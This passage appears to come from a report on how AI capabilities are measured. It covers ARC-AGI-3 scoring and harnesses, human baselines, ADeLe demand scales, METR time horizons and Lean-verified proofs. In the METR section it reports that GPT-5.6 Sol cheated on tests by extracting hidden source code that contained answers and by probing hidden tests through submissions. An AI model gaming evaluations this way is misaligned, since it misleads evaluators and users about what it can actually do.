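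Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. On that basis, it states that humans can solve 100% of the games, though this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

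No model scored above 0.5% at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that they often mistook a new game for a familiar one, such as Tetris or Frogger. GPT-5.5 treated one game like Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, and wasted its moves as a result. In another game, Opus 4.7 discovered that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. Both models could notice the effect of a single move without understanding how the game worked.

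Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### How the score works, and where it stops

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, because ARC Prize wants to measure how efficiently a system learns. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula used by the official scoring program:

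level score = min(1.15, (human actions / AI actions)²)

The human figure is roughly the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. Suppose it is 10. A system that takes 20 actions scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 actions scores (10/100)², or 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises systems that win by trying everything. The second system would get zero on the official leaderboard, because ARC Prize saves money by stopping a run once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

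At launch, the rules capped the score for each level at 100% and used the second-best of ten players as the human reference, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The revised rules raise the cap to 115%. A system that takes 9 actions where the human reference takes 10 already reaches that cap, so one that takes 5 scores no higher.

A system still can't score more than 100% on a whole game. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, and the weighted average of their scores can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The extra 15 points on a level can therefore only make up for inefficiency elsewhere in the same game. If a system takes 9 actions to a human's 10 on each of the first four levels, but 12 to a human's 10 on the last and hardest level, it scores (1.15 × 10 + 0.694 × 5) / 15, or 99.8%.

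The final score can't measure performance above the human reference. In one set of runs, Astra used fewer actions than the reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A successor that used 70% fewer would still score at most 100%. The action counts can show such an improvement, but only until a system solves the level in the fewest possible actions.

The formula also doesn't count computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system can reason for any length of time between actions without losing points. Astra's score of 62.7% cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $470 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The test therefore measures how much experience a system needs to learn a game, which is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency, but not how much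 computation it needs to use that experience.

### The dispute over the harness

At launch, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. Tests with a harness from Duke University supported this policy. The harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that the harness's hand-made strategies did not carry over to unfamiliar games.

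In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official harness was limiting its models' performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move from a record of past actions and brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest parts. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning between moves and summarised older material instead of losing it, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

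The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unsound because Opus 5 got its score on the private games, which are harder. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

Chollet accepted much of the objection. He ruled out any harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use, if developers report them and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses its developer's compaction method.

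Astra's scores depended heavily on the harness. Its best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which also cost less. Across reasoning settings, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The 37-point gap between Astra's two best scores is larger than the 32-point gap between Astra and Opus 5 on the Standard harness.

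Many news outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW corrected this in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, since both scores come from the Standard harness.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, though, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot every thought after each move and had only a page of notes would also do much worse. The Standard harness partly tests how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a useful skill but different from discovering the rules of a game.

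Both scores depend partly on software outside the model. A language model can't play a game without a harness, the software that controls what the model sees and what information is kept. Chollet usefully distinguishes software that supplies a general ability, such as memory, from software that supplies part of the solution. Very high scores from other harnesses need to be checked for the second kind of help. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. Outside developers normally have access only to the 25 public games, and ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on those by replaying human moves.

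### Small models trained only on puzzles

Very small models can also do well on the first version of the test. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has 7 million parameters and improves its answer by passing it repeatedly through the same network. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Mithil Vakde, an independent researcher, got similar scores with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training it from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics processor.

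*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the IT company Cognizant, reports a better result from a model with 75 million parameters, about a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The model's vocabulary has 14 tokens, ten for colours and four for the layout of the grids, so it can't read or write words. Cognizant gave the model each cell's row and column, and trained it on recoloured, rotated, reflected and enlarged versions of puzzles. The training included the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the answers. The model got two attempts at each puzzle in the public evaluation set.

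Its 76% is slightly higher than the o3 preview's score in the cheaper run, although the two models took different sets of puzzles. A model that can only transform grids can therefore reach a score that people took in 2024 as a sign of progress towards general intelligence. Cognizant's engineers supplied much of what the model needed by building into its training the knowledge that rotating a puzzle or changing its colours usually leaves the underlying rule intact. By Chollet's definition, an estimate of the model's intelligence has to discount its skill for such built-in knowledge.

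On ARC-AGI-2, the same approach scored only about 17%, or 22% with eight models combined. A team from NVIDIA won the 2025 competition by scoring 24% on the private puzzles with a 4-billion-parameter model, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. A program with no neural network came fairly close, solving 13% of the public puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes this program, which searches for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces the examples. These specialised systems are far cheaper than large language models, but they still score much lower on ARC-AGI-2.

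### Whether the tasks stayed new

For several years, larger pretraining runs alone barely raised scores on these tests. But every general model that has since scored above 90% on the first two versions is a large pretrained model with further training in reasoning. The small models' results suggest that the breadth of large models helps once puzzles combine several rules.

It is harder to tell whether training in reasoning gave models a general ability to learn new rules or a lot of practice with this kind of rule. The best evidence should come from models finished before a new version of the test appeared, and those models scored about 3% or less on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.5% or less on ARC-AGI-3. These scores are less informative than they look. ARC Prize deliberately looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so low scores at launch are partly a result of how it chose the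 tasks, as with Humanity's Last Exam. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3 also discarded the models' reasoning.

Later scores have the opposite problem, because developers have had time to prepare. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize attributed the model's 30.2% to better reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored lower than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though a single private benchmark can't establish whether Anthropic did this.

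The scores may still be meaningful despite this preparation, because Astra had to discover the rules of private games that differed from the public ones, and it usually did so in fewer moves than people. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games also learns the next one faster, but still has to learn it. However, the genre may have become familiar to Astra, so a high score doesn't show how well it would learn in a genre it hadn't been trained on.

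ARC Prize credits reasoning models with the first real signs of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. It also argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that this ability still depends on how well training has covered a subject, and that preparation inflated later scores on the first two versions of the test. In spring 2026 Chollet said that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra was AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world. It also acknowledged that it had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they could win the games.

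ARC Prize plans to release a new version of ARC-AGI each year up to the fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). Case and Danger describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate such innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. An open-ended task has no fixed winning position, so ARC Prize couldn't score it by counting the moves a system takes to win.

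## Comparisons with people, and where the human standard gives out

ARC-AGI-3 compares AI systems with members of the public. If ARC Prize had recruited keen puzzle players instead, they would probably have needed fewer moves, and every AI system would have scored lower for the same play. Any claim that a system has reached "human level" also depends on which people it is compared with.

### What "human level" leaves out

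In 2017 CheXNet, a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its comparison group. Since hardly anyone can read an X-ray, it was also better than 99% of humanity. "Human level" could refer to either comparison. The term also doesn't specify how much time people had, which tools they could use or how the testers paid them. Someone who gets a flat fee per question has little reason to spend an hour on a hard one, so a low human score may reflect the fee more than the difficulty of the questions.

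*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues found widespread faults, including small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and human scores with no margin of error. Suppose ten people average 70% on a test, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The margin of error on that average is about 11 points either way, so a model that scores 76% may not be better than the population those people came from.

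*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, would make such faults easier to see. Under the standard, developers should state how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference. Better reporting doesn't improve the baseline itself, but it lets readers see when a model has beaten only ten graduate students, for example.

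### Rating what a question demands

Even a careful human baseline applies to only one test, so when a harder test replaces a saturated one, people have to take the new test too. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this by rating the questions instead of testing people on them. *Nature* published their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), in 2026.

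ADeLe has 18 scales, each for one kind of demand. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it contains. The amount of work has its own scale because ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum but need no more mathematical ability. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to "5+". For example, the well-known puzzle that asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

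The language model GPT-4o used written rules to make these ratings for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A system's ability on a scale is the level at which its success rate falls to 50%. If a system gets 80% of level-2 reasoning questions right, 50% of level-3 questions and 15% of level-4 questions, its reasoning ability is 3.

Testers can then compare a system's abilities with the demands of a new question. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is too low. To make more accurate forecasts, the team trained a prediction program on the ratings and the results of 15 language models. It predicted success on individual questions better than programs that worked directly from the text, especially on tasks and benchmarks it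 hadn't seen. This is better evidence of a general measure than Kearns's predictions, which were made within one collection of tasks.

In these results, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while reasoning improved in models trained to reason at length. This agrees with the comparisons of released models, in which pretraining largely determined knowledge and post-training made a big difference in mathematics.

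Ability scores from ADeLe don't depend on which other systems took the test, unlike those from item response theory in its usual form. The scales also have no upper limit in principle, but their top category is "5 or above". If a system gets 60% of the questions in that category right, testers know only that its ability is above the bottom of the category. Extending the scales requires someone to judge how demanding harder questions are, which may be impossible for anyone who can't answer them. Fermat's last theorem, for example, can be stated in one line but took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove.

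### Levels as shares of humanity

ADeLe's levels don't show how a system compares with people. Romero and colleagues try to give them that meaning with a formula:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, and B is the base of the scale. With B = 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3, because 1/1,000 is 10⁻³. A level would mean the same thing whatever test the question came from.

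Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero's team used language models to estimate p. They gave each model a question with its answer, the success rate in one sample of people, and descriptions of that sample and of the target population. To check the method, the team had the models estimate a whole sample's success rate from the rate in a subgroup, such as its older members.

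On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, adjusting the subgroup's success rates with language models reduced the average error from about 7 percentage points to between 3 and 4. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the adjustment made the estimates worse. Their correlation with the true success rates was about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates.

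Extrapolating from a subgroup to the sample that contains it is also much easier than extrapolating from a sample to all of humanity, including people who never went to school. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western biases and that errors grew with cultural distance. They think better models and calibration could reduce the errors, but checking an estimate for the whole world would still require testing a sample of the world's population.

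Errors that look small in percentage points can also be large on this scale. Overestimating the share by three percentage points lowers the level from 0.30 to 0.28 if the true share is 50%, but from 3 to 1.5 if it is 0.1%. Estimates for very hard questions may have smaller errors, but we can learn little about them from the average error because easy questions far outnumbered hard ones in the data.

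Romero's team also used the estimates to check whether each step in ADeLe's ratings makes success ten times rarer. Each step made success about 32 times rarer on the scale for the amount of work in a question, and about 5 times rarer on the scale for knowledge. At level 3, about one person in 33,000 would therefore succeed on the first scale, and about one in 130 on the second. On the comprehension scale the factor was close to 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. Until the scales are adjusted, the same level on two of them doesn't represent the same human achievement.

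The formula gives every question that nobody can answer the same infinite level, because p is zero. With about 8 billion people alive, the highest finite level is 9.9, for a question that exactly one person can answer. Researchers could fit a smooth curve to human success rates and extend it to questions that nobody can answer, but the levels of those questions would depend on the curve's shape, with no human data to correct it.

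### Measuring difficulty in working time

Tasks of very different difficulty can also be compared by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the system itself works, which is usually several times shorter.

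According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task.

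METR then fits a logistic curve to each system's results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so it can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the system has a 50% chance on a 12-hour task, an 80% chance on a 3-hour task and a 99% chance on a task of about 7 minutes. Someone who needs 80% reliability should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than the headline figure. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% ones, which would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to a few broken ones.

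A model that succeeds half the time on average may succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
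| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

METR (2026) published the first four rows in January, before it corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March. The last row comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

Even a moderate change in the tasks can alter the trend. In January METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones. Its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though the models hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons grew very quickly on both sets of tasks, but small changes in the measured speed of progress may come from the choice of tasks.

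### What working time leaves out

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to measuring their difficulty by how long they take people. Some tasks take a person a long time but are easy for a computer, such as multiplying two 50-digit numbers. METR excludes some such cases by requiring that a task can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. Among METR's tasks, those that take people longer are generally harder for AI systems too. This supports using human time to predict AI success on similar tasks, but not to compare the difficulty of a day of programming with that of a day of negotiation.

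In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the people METR timed are a small, biased sample, and that the tasks are unrealistic because a program can score them and few involve other people or scarce resources. METR largely accepts the point about realism. Its two-hour tasks are ones a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need less time. AI systems also do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

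Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with data on OpenAI's internal work. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly than projected from METR's chart. This suggests that a trend from neat, self-contained tasks is a poor forecast for work with unclear goals, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

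### Why the time horizon became unreadable

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks on which the system usually succeeds and longer ones on which it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence of where its ability ended. Lee explains that this is why the interval around its estimate reaches 66 hours, and why the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical accident. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

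The collection had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. It relied on estimates for the other 26, so the human standard for the longest tasks was itself partly guesswork. Measuring these times is expensive. Timing three professionals on a single 40-hour task takes 120 hours of paid work, and more if some of them fail.

Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests.

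| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same runs. The gap is so large because there were few long tasks, so the estimate depended heavily on a few decisions about what counted as a fair solution. Counting every cheat as a failure is sensible for judging whether users can rely on the model, but it may underestimate what the model could have done without cheating. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

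In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

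Adding longer tasks extends the range of the time horizon, but not beyond everything people can do, because a task that no person could complete has no human working time. The horizon also doesn't account for speed or quality. Two systems that pass the same week-long tasks get the same result, even if one finishes each task in an hour and writes much better programs.

### Question writers, answer keys, norms and judges

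These attempts at a better unit still rely on people, and each of the four jobs people do in a test becomes harder in a different way as AI systems improve.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, analyse the supply of questions with an economic model. The usefulness of a question for comparing leading systems is

usefulness = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

where φ is greatest, as in item response theory, when difficulty and capability are equal, and exposure runs from 0 to 1 according to how predictable the question has become. A perfectly matched question with an exposure of 0.5 is half as useful as a new one. As capability rises, only the hardest questions stay useful. Esposito and Zhang assume that these require increasingly rare experts, so the cost of each further step in difficulty keeps growing.

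They also expect private companies to spend too little on good tests. Suppose a new set of questions is worth $10 million to society and costs $3 million to produce, but the producer can earn only $2 million from it. The producer won't make it, even though society would gain.

The assumption about experts is plausible for academic exams but doesn't hold everywhere. ARC-AGI-3 separated leading systems with games that need no specialist knowledge. Some very hard questions are easy to write. A computer can instantly multiply two large primes to produce a number that is hard to factor, and mathematicians have already stated many conjectures that nobody has been able to prove. A shortage of experts therefore limits the supply of questions that someone must be able to answer in advance more than the supply of questions in general. AI systems haven't yet made up for this shortage at METR, where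 staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

Even a carefully written answer key can penalise a better system. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines a system that detects cancers on scans before any doctor can see them. Suppose doctors find 50 cancers in a set of scans, and the system finds the same 50 and 10 more. The key counts those 10 as false alarms, so only 83% of the system's positive results appear correct. A system that copied the doctors exactly would get 100%. A year later the 10 patients may have cancers that doctors can see, but the score will change only if someone checks.

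Treatment is harder to judge, because doctors who reject a recommendation never see what it would have done. Doctors who were unsure could test the treatment in a randomised trial, so Manheim goes too far in concluding that they couldn't tell at all whether it was better than theirs. But they would first have to take the idea seriously enough to run a trial, and a strange recommendation from a superhuman system may look just like one from a bad system.

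Human norms can't show how far a system exceeds them. For example, Manheim says that self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than people, but since they must obey speed limits made for human drivers, their record doesn't show whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

Judges may be unable to tell a better answer from one that is merely different. Manheim suggests that grandmasters in the 1970s could have ranked chess programs well by grading their moves. By the late 1990s this would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won. If a grandmaster chooses the best move in 70% of positions, a perfect program will agree with the grandmaster 70% of the time. A much weaker program that makes different mistakes may agree just as often, and would then get the same grade from a grandmaster who grades by agreement.

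Researchers often report too little about their judges for readers to tell whether the judges could follow the answers. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined papers in which people evaluated long texts written by language models. Of these papers, 23% didn't report the number of judges, and 65% gave no information about the platform used to recruit them.

### When "superhuman" has a clear meaning

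Some claims of superhuman performance are clear despite these difficulties. We can say that a pocket calculator is superhuman at multiplying ten-digit numbers quickly, because the task is precise, the comparison group is everyone, and anyone can check the answers. Manheim accepts that people can recognise superhuman performance in chess from the results of games, in mathematics from proofs of things people couldn't prove, and in driving from accident rates. None of this evidence depends on whether an expert would have made the same choice.

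The meaning of "superhuman" is clearer when the task is narrow. A system could be superhuman at predicting which patients will develop cancer within five years, and researchers could confirm this by checking its predictions against the patients' later health. It is much less clear what "superhuman" would mean for deciding whether a treatment is worth its side effects to a particular patient, because two excellent doctors may disagree and later events may not show which of them was right.

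## Tasks marked by a proof, a program or events

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so a weak examiner can sometimes mark a far more capable system. A person factoring 8,051 by hand might divide it by each prime in turn, and the first that works is 83, the 23rd prime. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 by 97. The difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the number. In 2020 a team used about 2,700 years of processor time to factor a 250-digit number, but a laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second.

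An examiner can check answers to some tasks using a proof, a program that measures the result, or later events. Such a test doesn't need an answer key or a judge who could have solved the problem, so it can still distinguish between systems that are all better than the examiner.

### Unsolved problems as test questions

The problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 4 have answers that their authors know. Epoch AI has also made FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of 50 previously unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), mathematicians graded these problems by significance so that readers can judge how much a solution matters.

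Each of the 50 problems asks for a concrete object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but that a program can check. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out three drawbacks of this format. Most open problems don't fit it, because they ask for a proof of a general statement. The checking programs can be faulty, and in July 2026 Epoch removed two problems because their programs might have missed correct solutions. The object may also not exist. Epoch estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems are unsolvable, so a perfect system might score between 60% and 90%.

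Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark avoids these problems by requiring formal proofs, which a computer can check step by step. Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose the most interesting and apparently difficult ones, which became 68 conjectures. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture, so false conjectures can be included too. It gets one attempt, without human help, and has a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

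A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. Astra's lead is unlikely to be luck, because it solved the same two conjectures in all ten of its attempts, each time for less than $300, and the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. The counts alone would not rule out luck. If we treat the 68 as a sample of similar problems, Astra's success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%, and a model with no successes could have a rate of up to 5%.

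The budget greatly affects the score. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the main run, but this cost $405, so it doesn't count. (OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, and the harness had let it spend nearly twice the intended amount.) With more attempts and larger budgets, costing over $220,000 in total, Astra resolved five. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, 17 of the 68 had been solved by someone, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. The score is therefore 3% for one model on a fixed budget, 7% for the same model with repeated attempts and larger budgets, and 25% for anyone with any budget, and only the first is a fair basis for comparing models.

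The conjecture that cost $405 to disprove dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two selections add up to the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, however small the fraction, some set of n such numbers has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

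It is hard to say how much ability this took. A problem open for 95 years may need a new theory, or only an untried combination of known methods. Bloom says many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Item response theory can't be used to estimate the missing difficulties, because nobody has yet succeeded on 51 of the 68 problems.

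A fixed set of problems at least records failures. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. OpenAI didn't disclose how many, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*. Ten solutions from 20 attempts would be much stronger evidence of ability than ten from 10,000.

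Problems listed as open may also have been solved already. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Finding them is useful, but it tests how well a model searches the literature.

### What a formal proof guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks the steps, and it can check proofs that it could never have found. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*).

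But the kernel checks a proof only against the statement that someone has typed in. Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. If someone leaves out the word "positive" when translating it into Lean, a system can "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the kernel will accept the disproof. People therefore have to check that the formal statement, including every definition it depends on, means what the mathematicians meant. For the Erdős benchmark, Bloom reviewed the 18 statements that Epoch had translated automatically. A program called Comparator then checks that each submission proves exactly the agreed statement and doesn't assume the result.

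The largest test of this procedure so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof while working with Claude, and it takes up 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Specialists had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's shared library, Mathlib. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept an invalid proof.

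Alpöge's work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, and nobody has read the whole argument. Reading it at 50 pages a day would take about 14 years. Lean can still check the answer, but it can't show how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed, so the result doesn't measure Claude alone.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is right. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its system had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The system produced a written proof and a Lean proof that a smooth fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth force, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the two proofs differ. For one estimate, the written version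 needs a bound on four more derivatives of a function than it controls, while the closest Lean version needs a bound on five more and so establishes less. Elsewhere the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument.

They show how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave Astra a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof that used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The kernel accepted the Lean proof, but that doesn't make the original argument valid.

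Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. The mismatch does little to weaken the result as a test of ability, since finding a valid proof demonstrates ability whatever is written in the paper. It matters more to mathematicians who want to learn from the written version, because they still have to check it themselves.

### Checking falls behind

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If two specialists each spent a week on every manuscript, the review would take about 28 person-years. Lean greatly reduces the work of checking the logic, but people still have to confirm the statements, decide which results matter and extract the ideas.

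The larger claims had reached different stages by late November. Hindustan Times reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven problems, said in September that one of them, Navier–Stokes, had "apparently been settled". The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted. In the same report, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claim that a fluid can reach infinite speed without any outside force. They had not released a file of numbers needed to check a key step, so nobody else could verify the whole proof.

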